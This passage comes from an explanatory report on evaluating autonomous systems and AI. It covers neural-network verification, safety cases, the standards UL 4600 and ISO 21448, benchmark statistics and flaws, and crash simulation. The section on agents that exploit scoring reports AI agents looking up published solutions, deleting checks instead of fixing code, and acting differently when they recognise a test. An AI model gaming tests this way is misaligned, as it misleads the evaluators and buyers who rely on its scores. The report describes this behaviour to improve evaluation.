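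They still found collisions, including in the original system without rounding. The networks were an early prototype, so this does not mean that aircraft in service are unsafe. But the earlier theorems about single advisories did not establish that the system performed its intended function of avoiding collisions.

### How large a network engineers can verify now

Verification programs have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex needed more than 100 hours for its proofs of the first property alone.

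The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, the numbers learned in training. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property states that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph, in some cases to all of them, cannot make the network misclassify it. These proofs are useful against tampering, but they don't show that the network will classify other photographs correctly.

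Small networks can also be hard to verify. On two image networks of a different design, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 questions. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample, and none did. But ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks, and seven of the other 12 programs, including the winner, gave at least one such answer. Rounding in computer arithmetic is one cause of such errors, and Katz and colleagues had already warned that their safeguards against it did not guarantee correct results. In the long term, the organisers want every program to supply a proof that others can check.

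### Matching the technique to the system

In June 2024 about 30 specialists in verification and robotics met in the Netherlands to discuss which techniques suit which systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how one group rated case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk, the openness of the environment, the difficulty of perception and how quickly a person would have to take over. If someone rated the techniques on the same scales, an engineer could pick one whose strengths match the system's difficulties. For example, runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a system while it operates, suits high-risk systems because the monitor can block a dangerous manoeuvre.

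The ratings are the group's subjective judgement, and the method cannot recommend anything until the techniques have ratings too. The case studies are a better guide for now:

| System | What engineers needed to know | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot with written rules | Whether its rules lead to the right decisions | Model checking |
| Overhead robot in a simulated warehouse | Whether it keeps its distance from a worker | Runtime verification |
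| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes | Whether it interprets sonar images correctly and avoids obstacles | Neural-network verification, analysis of the whole control loop, simulation |
| Robot that hands table legs to a worker | Whether the worker is looking and has a grip before the handover | Formal verification, simulated tests, physical experiments |

The household robot suits model checking because it follows explicit rules, like the robot at the lift. In the table-leg example, researchers used the results of each technique to correct the models or requirements behind the others. Another team combined proofs with runtime monitors for a robot arm that grasps space debris. Some of the arm's 20 requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but experiments on a physical arm exposed hardware limits.

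Engineers can also divide a system into parts and verify each one with a different technique. Each part then has a specification of the form "if these assumptions hold, this part guarantees that result". At the hospital, if the sensor detects every passenger, the control software guarantees that the robot stays out of occupied lifts. Engineers must then show separately that the sensor does detect every passenger. Some goals cannot be specified precisely, such as Farrell and colleagues' example of a robot that should "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". They also regard it as an open question how to combine results from different techniques into one defensible argument.

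### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case gives engineers a place to put such an argument, though it doesn't tell them how much confidence the combined evidence deserves. Its main parts are claims about the system, evidence that establishes relevant facts, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Part of the hospital's safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The robot will not hit a passenger in the lift.
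- **Argument:** The passenger door stays shut while the robot is inside, so the robot could hit a passenger only by entering an occupied lift. It will not do so if the control software works as designed and the sensor detects every passenger.
- **Evidence about the software:** The model checker's result, and a review which found that the installed program matches the model.
- **Evidence about the sensor:** In 3,000 trials with a person in the lift, the sensor missed nobody.

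Even with no misses in 3,000 independent trials, the sensor's true miss rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the lift is occupied at 100 of the robot's checks each week, the robot would enter an occupied lift about once every ten weeks. The hospital would need to run many more trials, add a second sensor or make a more modest claim.

A reviewer might also notice that everyone in the trials was standing, but a patient in a wheelchair could sit below the sensor's beam. Specialists call such a reason for doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a safety case for a small drone. The developers claim that the drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is that the wind may be rougher higher up.

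*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same approach to the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. One claim in its example is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. If someone doubts the evidence for that claim, the developer can refute the doubt, reduce the problem, or ask whoever approves the system to accept the remaining risk. If the doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor reduce it, the case fails. The hospital could refute the doubt about its sensor by testing it with wheelchair users and finding no misses. If the sensor missed any of them, the hospital could fit a lower one and repeat the trials.

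### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. The evaluation centres on a safety case, in which the developer must support its safety claims with arguments and evidence that cover design, operation and maintenance. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. It lists many topics and common mistakes for the developer to consider, and it requires an independent assessment.

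UL 4600 also calls for developers to measure whether their claims hold once the product is in service. If the hospital followed it and claimed that the sensor misses fewer than 1 passenger in 10,000, it would count the misses and reopen the safety case if there were too many. But the developer sets its own targets, as with NIST's TEVV-Athlon.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, either because the design cannot cope with some situation or because a person misuses the vehicle in a foreseeable way. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A car that brakes hard in response could cause a crash even though every component is working as designed.

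The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Engineers improve the design or restrict where the car drives | Engineers look for these through varied tests and driving |
| **Not hazardous** | Engineers confirm that the car copes | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |

The bus starts as an unknown hazardous scenario. When a test car brakes for one, the scenario becomes known. After engineers have corrected the software and tested it again, they can reclassify the scenario as known and not hazardous. The aim is to make both hazardous groups, known and unknown, small enough that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Developers can test the known scenarios directly, but they cannot list the ones they have never thought of, so they have to argue indirectly, for instance from how rarely new hazards still turn up after long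 and varied driving. That argument depends on the variety, because a million kilometres on dry motorways would reveal little about buses in a snowy city.

ISO 21448 also relies on an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviewers judge before release whether the evidence supports it. A formal proof can contribute to that evidence for the situations in its model, but it doesn't cover unknown scenarios, because nobody thought to model them.

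### The problem of confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite this confirmation bias because the people who write them start from the conclusion. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that many of those involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

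Supporters of safety cases reply that authors and reviewers must look for reasons for doubt, write them down and answer them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors and reviewers also develop counterclaims and whole counter-cases (arguments that the system is not safe).

Published safety cases seldom show this. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no doubts. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, some of them their own. Companies may record other doubts privately.

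Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each doubt. It records who raised the doubt and why, which part of the system it affects, how the developers answered it and what risk remains. It also keeps the arguments that reviewers rejected, so that a later reviewer can reopen them if conditions change. The researchers derived the card from 46 papers and tried it on two case studies, but they have not yet tested whether reviewers who use it find more problems.

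A card can only address a doubt that someone raises, and a developer could fill dozens of cards with easy objections. The reply is therefore much stronger when the reviewers are independent in the ways IEEE 1012 describes. At the hospital, a nurse who takes wheelchair users up in the lift every day might raise the most important objection within a minute of seeing the sensor.

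## Benchmark tests on fixed tasks

A benchmark test puts every system through the same trials and scores them all in the same way. Benchmarks are the usual way to compare AI models. A good one can settle a practical question, such as whether a robot's sensor detects wheelchair users, but precise-looking figures can also come from a bad benchmark.

### Searching legal documents

The TREC Legal Track, NIST's test of legal search software, scored programs by recall and precision. Suppose a program searches 100,000 emails and retrieves 2,400, of which 1,600 are relevant. Precision, the share of retrieved emails that are relevant, is 1,600 out of 2,400, or 67%. Recall, the share of all relevant emails that the program retrieved, is harder to measure because nobody knows how many it missed. The software is meant to spare people from reading the other 97,600, so the evaluators read a random 2,000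 of them and find 8 that are relevant. At that rate the program missed about 390, and recall is 1,600 out of 1,990, or 80%. Because 8 is a small count, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 68% to 90%.

A program needs to do well on both measures. One that retrieved all 100,000 emails would have perfect recall and a precision of 2%.

IEEE cited the TREC studies as a model, partly because the tasks came from a real legal problem and scientists and lawyers worked on them together. The problem also suits a benchmark unusually well. Evaluators have the whole document collection, so they can sample from everything the software will face. The software also doesn't have to be perfect, since two human reviewers tend to agree on no more than 70% of the documents they label relevant. Most autonomous systems work in more open settings, where nobody can list all the cases they will face.

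### Building a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix faults in real software, shows the usual steps in a benchmark test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as an improved version of SWE-bench.

1. **Define the quality.** OpenAI wanted to measure how well a model does software engineering without help.
2. **Sample tasks.** The original SWE-bench drew on faults that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems, with three people on each, and OpenAI kept 500.
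3. **Fix the conditions.** Every agent gets a description of the fault and a copy of the code from before the repair.
4. **Score.** The agent passes if its repair makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. It never sees the tests.
5. **Report.** The score is the share of the 500 tasks that the agent passes.

The evidence can weaken at each step. The software engineering benchmark tests only the repair of faults in 12 Python projects. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on easily available data for their samples, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic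 simple, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

### How precise a score is

An agent that passes 370 of 500 tasks scores 74%. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger set, the standard error of that score is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or roughly 4 points. Halving it would take four times as many tasks.

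Suppose a rival agent passes 385 of the same tasks, or 77%. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the tasks on which their results differ are more informative than the overlap between their two intervals. If the rival alone passed 35 tasks and the original agent alone passed 20, the 95% interval for the rival's 3-point lead runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points, which is just enough to call the rival better. With counts of 115 and 100, the lead would still be 3 points but could easily be due to chance. Readers can rarely make this comparison from published results. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

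The margin also depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 paper, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). If an agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 74%, because running the test again would not change the score. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 4 points, because a different 500 tasks could have given a different score.

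Buyers nearly always care about tasks that are not in the test, so the relevant measure for them is generalized accuracy. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval for generalized accuracy is valid only if the test resembles a random sample of the larger population of tasks, which is doubtful when the test's builders used whatever data was available.

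NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are widely used in other fields and estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. An AI model with *a* = 1.05 has a 74% chance of answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0) correctly, and a 51% chance when *d* = 1. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST showed that this method can give narrower intervals than a simple average, though it requires more assumptions about the data. The estimates can also help identify unusual questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the difficulty that the question writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the AI models.

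### Repeated runs

AI agents can differ in the same way as the two delivery robots that each completed 90% of their trips. Suppose agent A always solves the same 90% of tasks, while agent B has a 90% chance on every task, independently each time. The gap between them grows as each repeats its tasks:

| Share of tasks on which the agent succeeds | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| In a single run | 90% | 90% |
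| In all of three runs | 90% | 73% |
| In all of eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| In at least one of eight runs | 90% | Almost 100% |

The 43% is 0.9⁸. For a real agent, evaluators estimate the success rate *p* on each task, then average *p*⁸ over all the tasks.

The row that matters depends on the use. A programmer who can check eight attempts automatically and keep one that works should look at the last row and choose B, while a hospital that wants eight consecutive correct deliveries should choose A. Developers sometimes report the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which is a fair measure for the programmer but very misleading for the hospital.

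Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group that developed the consistency measure for AI agents, describes tests of 14 models with five runs per task. Five runs give only a rough estimate of reliability on any one task, since an agent with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five about one time in twenty. The results become informative only over many tasks. The group also changed the conditions between runs. Agents often coped with server failures but had trouble with instructions reworded to mean the same thing, a weakness that a benchmark with only one wording per task would miss.

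### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a three-part draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and took comments until 31 March.

According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should then record whether each benchmark measures that quality directly or only something related to it. For instance, if a hospital wants software to answer patients' letters, a benchmark of medical exam questions would at best measure something related.

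The second part covers building and running the test. Evaluators have to decide how to word the tasks, how many times to run each one, what tools the model may use and how to score its answers. Smith reports that NIST considers the decision about whether to allow internet access particularly important, because a model that can search online may find the answers to the tasks there.

The third part covers analysis and reporting. NIST wants evaluators to state the uncertainty of each score and to avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

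Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well. If they then report its score on those same tasks, the score will be too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and European bodies, therefore suggests splitting the tasks into three sets. With 500 tasks, an evaluator might use 5 to explore, 375 to tune the instructions and 120 for the final score. This prevents tuning from inflating the score but makes the score less precise, because with 120 tasks instead of 500, the margin of error around a score of 74% grows from 4 percentage points to 8. The network calls these proportions a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks may do better to tune less.

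Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on what models can do and treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They are probably right about agents that act without supervision, since a single run gives little evidence of consistency.

### Leaked answers

Language models learn from public text and code, which may include a benchmark's tasks and answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from different companies (versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce, word for word, the original repair or details of the problem description for some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash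 did this when given only the task's identification number.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not clearly call for. While working on the problem, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points the leaks added. A more direct check is to write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues note that researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and that scores fell significantly.

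Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent models from seeing them before the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on data they cannot have seen. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes.

### Faulty tasks and graders

There are many mistakes to find. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test of AI agents. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if, and only if, it has succeeded. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second. Some of the faults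 were large:

| Benchmark | What agents do | What Zhu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers | An agent that returns empty answers succeeds on 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | An agent can score 100% without completing any job |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Weak tests overstate correct answers by 31 percentage points |
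| WebArena | Use websites | Crude text matching overstates performance by 5.2% |

An agent that does nothing passes some τ-bench tasks because some customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. It scored higher than a working agent built on the model GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Benchmark builders can catch this sort of fault in an afternoon by running a program that does nothing.

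Graders also fail good work. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way, for example with a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other 5.1% had various faults.

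The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and easy tasks are probably flawed less often. That is still about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If agents could not legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement, and a score much above 84% would have been a reason to suspect leaks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, still lists results for 484 of the tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

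OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken, yet the leading score had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so flaws in the benchmark could raise scores as well as lower them, and these effects did not necessarily cancel out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

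Such problems also occur outside coding. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 168 benchmarks in nine fields. The agent reported critical faults, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answers in the key, in more than 25.7% of the tasks. Experts reviewed its findings to check how often it was right. A reported fault does not always change a score.

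An audit also needs to sample both passes and failures to determine whether a benchmark's overall score is too high or too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and sorts them into real failures, grading errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to tell. This sample can reveal good work that graders rejected, but it excludes any bad work they accepted.

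### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent may also pass a test in a way the test's builders never intended. For *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, searched its own test records and found agents that had looked up published solutions or had removed a check from the code instead of fixing the fault. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for this behaviour attempted to cheat in some runs.

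A working shortcut can raise a score substantially. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a known shortcut in five cases and finds that the shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain came from a benchmark whose grader gave full marks to an empty submission, and the smallest from a set of science tasks in which agents could reach the answers. The researchers picked cases where they had already confirmed a shortcut, so these figures don't show how large the effect usually is.

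Shortcuts also make comparisons unfair. NIST (2025) notes that they effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. A buyer who picks the top-scoring agent may get the one most likely to ignore the rules.

Evaluators can cut off internet access, keep answers out of the agent's reach and read the records of what it did. Reading the records matters most, because evaluators cannot tell from a score of 74% whether the agent repaired the code or deleted the check. This has limits, because some models recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently in use.

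### Saturation

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the leading models. Suppose two models score 97% and 98% on 500 tasks, a difference of five tasks. The confidence interval around each score extends more than a percentage point in either direction. If the answer key is wrong on ten tasks, it has twice as many errors as the five-task gap between the models.

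This can happen fast, as when the leading score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer reported scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which several models exceed 90%. Developers may drop a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost or an unflattering result, so a missing score does not prove that a model did well or badly.

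A saturated benchmark can still serve as a minimum standard. If most current models score above 90% and a vendor's product scores 60%, the buyer learns that the product is worse than most at the benchmark's tasks.

### Tasks unlike the real work

A benchmark can measure the wrong activity even if it has a secret answer key, a perfect grader and thousands of tasks. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in a made-up conversation. Some 81% used exact matching, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the one in the key, so it suits arithmetic but not tasks like writing letters to patients.

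Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what its name suggested. The review covers papers up to 2024, leaves out most benchmarks published by companies, and relies largely on one reader's judgement of each paper. When two people read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The percentages could change with different readers, but the share of complete real-world tasks is so low that the main finding would probably hold.

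The opposite risk is testing only what is easy to grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring leads evaluators to favour qualities that a machine can score. In coding, a machine can check whether tests pass, but a project's maintainers may still reject a fix that passes them all.

### A physical test for robots

Robots also have standard benchmarks. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes F3244, a test method for the navigation of automated ground vehicles. Testers define a space with little room on either side of the vehicle and check whether it can travel through.

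For a hospital robot, the space might be a corridor with a right-angled turn, built from movable panels. The testers would fix the corridor's width, the floor surface, the load and the speed, and then repeat the run. Repeating runs takes time, but a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If a robot gets through 10 times out of 10, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes out of 30, that lower limit rises to about 90%.

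Two hospitals can compare robots this way even if neither has bought one. But in a navigation test the panels don't move, nobody leaves a bed in the way, and no nurse has to come and open a drawer, so the test covers even less of the job than the maker's practice course did.

### When a benchmark is worth running

Despite these faults, benchmarks are often the sensible place to start because they are quick to run. A hospital needs a week of real work to watch its robot make 500 trips, while an evaluator can run a software agent on 500 tasks overnight and do it again after every update. NIST says benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. According to Smith, they work best when tasks are structured and stable and someone can verify the answers, and less well when the work is subjective, changeable or shared with people. Evaluators need trials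 with users to find out whether people do better with the system than without it.

Benchmarks also give every system the same tasks, so a modest difference between two systems can be meaningful. Outsiders can rerun the test and look for mistakes. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench were possible because the tasks were public. Outsiders can't check a vendor's private demonstration this way, so it may have worse faults that go unnoticed.

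NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) drew on hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems and still held that no single measure could cover all of AI. Better construction does make benchmarks more useful. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests AI agents that try to improve scientific software, followed the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. The researchers first reproduced each published result, and people verified the reproductions. They then hid the final test data from the agent, used separate programs to score its work and look for cheating, and reported how much scores varied between runs. The main gap they acknowledge is that no human researchers attempted the same tasks, so the scores can rank the agents but don't show whether one would do better than a laboratory's own staff.

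## Simulation and staged scenarios

An autonomous car or drone has to cope with moving objects, unlike a robot on a test course with fixed panels, and its worst failures are collisions. Engineers study these in simulators and on closed tracks because serious collisions are too rare to wait for in traffic and too dangerous to provoke there.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, cite estimates that automated cars would have to drive more than 10 billion miles in the United States to show statistically how well they prevent fatal crashes. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If all of them ran the same software and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would take 25 years to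 drive 10 billion miles, and their makers would have replaced the software many times by then.

Some events are too dangerous to test with real people or in real settings, such as a child running in front of a car. On a track, engineers can pull a soft dummy across the road instead, and in a simulator they can repeat the event thousands of times. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where a crash could start a fire or an explosion. The drone's engineers used a laboratory and a simulated mine to study whether it could fly back safely after losing its signal.

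### From a street to a set of tests

Suppose the hospital buys a driverless shuttle to carry patients between two sites. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a framework that the hospital's engineers could apply like this:

1. They describe the operational domain. The shuttle will use streets with a limit of 30 km/h, by day, in dry or wet weather but not in snow.
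2. They derive scenarios from crash records, recordings of everyday traffic and expert knowledge. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.
3. They vary the parameters, such as how far ahead the pedestrian appears and how slippery the road is. Ten values for each of five parameters give 100,000 versions.
4. They run most versions in a simulator, repeat some on a track, and watch how the shuttle handles ordinary traffic on the road.
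5. They compare each result with a pass criterion.
6. They estimate how much of the operational domain the tests cover.

A small change in one parameter can turn a pass into a failure. At 30 km/h, a shuttle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres. If a wet road limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 13 metres and would hit a pedestrian who appears 12 metres ahead. A single test on a dry road would miss this failure. Op den Camp and de Gelder want tests to include ordinary scenarios as well as difficult ones, because difficult ones alone don't show how a system performs across its domain.

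Some pass criteria are simple. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum distance to the car in front, so each test gives a clear pass or fail. The same regulation also forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which is harder to judge. Braking from 30 km/h takes almost 6 metres, even without counting reaction time, so no driver could stop for a pedestrian who appears 4 metres ahead. But the engineers still have to consider whether the shuttle should have slowed down before it reached the van. Other requirements have no measure, such as the requirement that the vehicle aim to keep steady in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. For these, the manufacturer describes how the system responds, and the authority can check the reports and repeat a few tests.

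Covering the range of situations a system could meet is harder still. The 100,000 versions test one scenario thoroughly, but they don't test how the shuttle responds to an ambulance coming up behind it. Most scenario databases draw on a single region or country, so two European research projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, are linking them so that engineers can search many at once. SYNERGIES is also developing measures of how well a chosen set of scenarios covers an operational domain.

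### The arithmetic of rare failures

To estimate how often the shuttle would hit someone, engineers can have the simulator generate encounters at random, with each kind as common as it is on the road. If the true failure probability is *p* and they make *n* runs, the 95% margin of error, as a share of *p*, is about 1.96/√(*np*). For a margin of 20%, *np* has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, so the engineers need about 96/*p* runs, enough to produce about 96 failures.

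If the shuttle fails once in 1,000 encounters, the engineers need 96,000 runs. If it fails once in a million, they need 96 million. At ten seconds a run, 96 million runs would take one computer 30 years, or a thousand computers 11 days. The engineers might have to repeat the runs after the next software update.

Nearly all of those runs are uneventful, so engineers often use importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous encounters more frequently than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close ahead on a wet road in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases but never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. If the engineers simulate only the wet-road cases, about 9,600 runs will produce 96 failures. They multiply the observed 1% by 1/10,000 and get the same estimate,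 with the same margin of error, from a ten-thousandth of the runs.

In general, each failure in encounter *x* has a weight of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the probability of that encounter on the road and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

The method works only if the engineers know which kinds of encounter can cause failures. Suppose low sun also dazzles the shuttle's camera, causing a failure in 1 of every 500,000 ordinary encounters. The true rate is then about three in a million, but the engineers have left ordinary encounters out, so their estimate is still one in a million, plus or minus 20%. Adding 1,000 ordinary runs would hardly help, because they would have only a 1 in 500 chance of including a failure, and a single failure would raise the estimate to about 1,000 in a million.

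The weights can also be wrong. If the wet-road cases make up 1 encounter in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true rate is five times the estimate, and engineers need good traffic records, not more runs, to correct it. Op den Camp and de Gelder would use such records to estimate total risk. For each scenario, they multiply how often it occurs, how likely a crash is and how bad the injuries would be, then add up the results. An authority can compare the total with the risk from human drivers, but any error in the frequencies also affects the total.

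### Checking the simulator

All these estimates assume that the simulated shuttle behaves like the real one. To check this, engineers run the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator, preferably ones they did not use to adjust the simulator, and compare the results. They also need to check the models of sensors, brakes, people and weather separately, because two errors can cancel out in one test but not in the next.

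How accurate a simulator has to be depends on the question it is used to answer. If the real shuttle stops in 10 metres and the simulated one in 9.5, the difference doesn't matter when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. But if the pedestrian appears 9.8 metres ahead, the shuttle will stop in time in the simulation when it would hit the pedestrian in reality.

A simulator can match a system's overall failure rate without predicting which tests the system will fail. Suppose the shuttle fails 10 of 100 track tests and also fails 10 of the same 100 in simulation. If only one test appears in both sets of failures, the overlap is no more than chance would produce, and engineers cannot use the simulator to find out which situations are dangerous.

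The robot arm for grasping space debris performed worse in hardware than simulation had suggested. That result comes from one arm doing one task, so a shuttle's engineers cannot use it to estimate how large their own simulation error will be.

Robotics researchers have met this problem more widely. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, describes how shared simulators made robot tasks easier to measure from about 2015, but good scores in them did not establish that physical robots would work robustly. One response was to vary the simulated appearance and physics during training so that a robot did not depend on one version of the world. Test engineers can use the same idea when they do not know exactly how slippery the wet road is, by simulating the shuttle at every plausible value. Passing at all of these values is much more convincing than passing at the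 engineers' best guess.

### Re-running fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. They looked for every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. They used police reports and related records to reconstruct how the vehicles had moved in 72 crashes, then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software replacing one human driver at a time.

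In some simulations the car took the place of the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash. In others it replaced the responder, who had to react. Converted from the study's percentages, the results were:

| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

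In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind.

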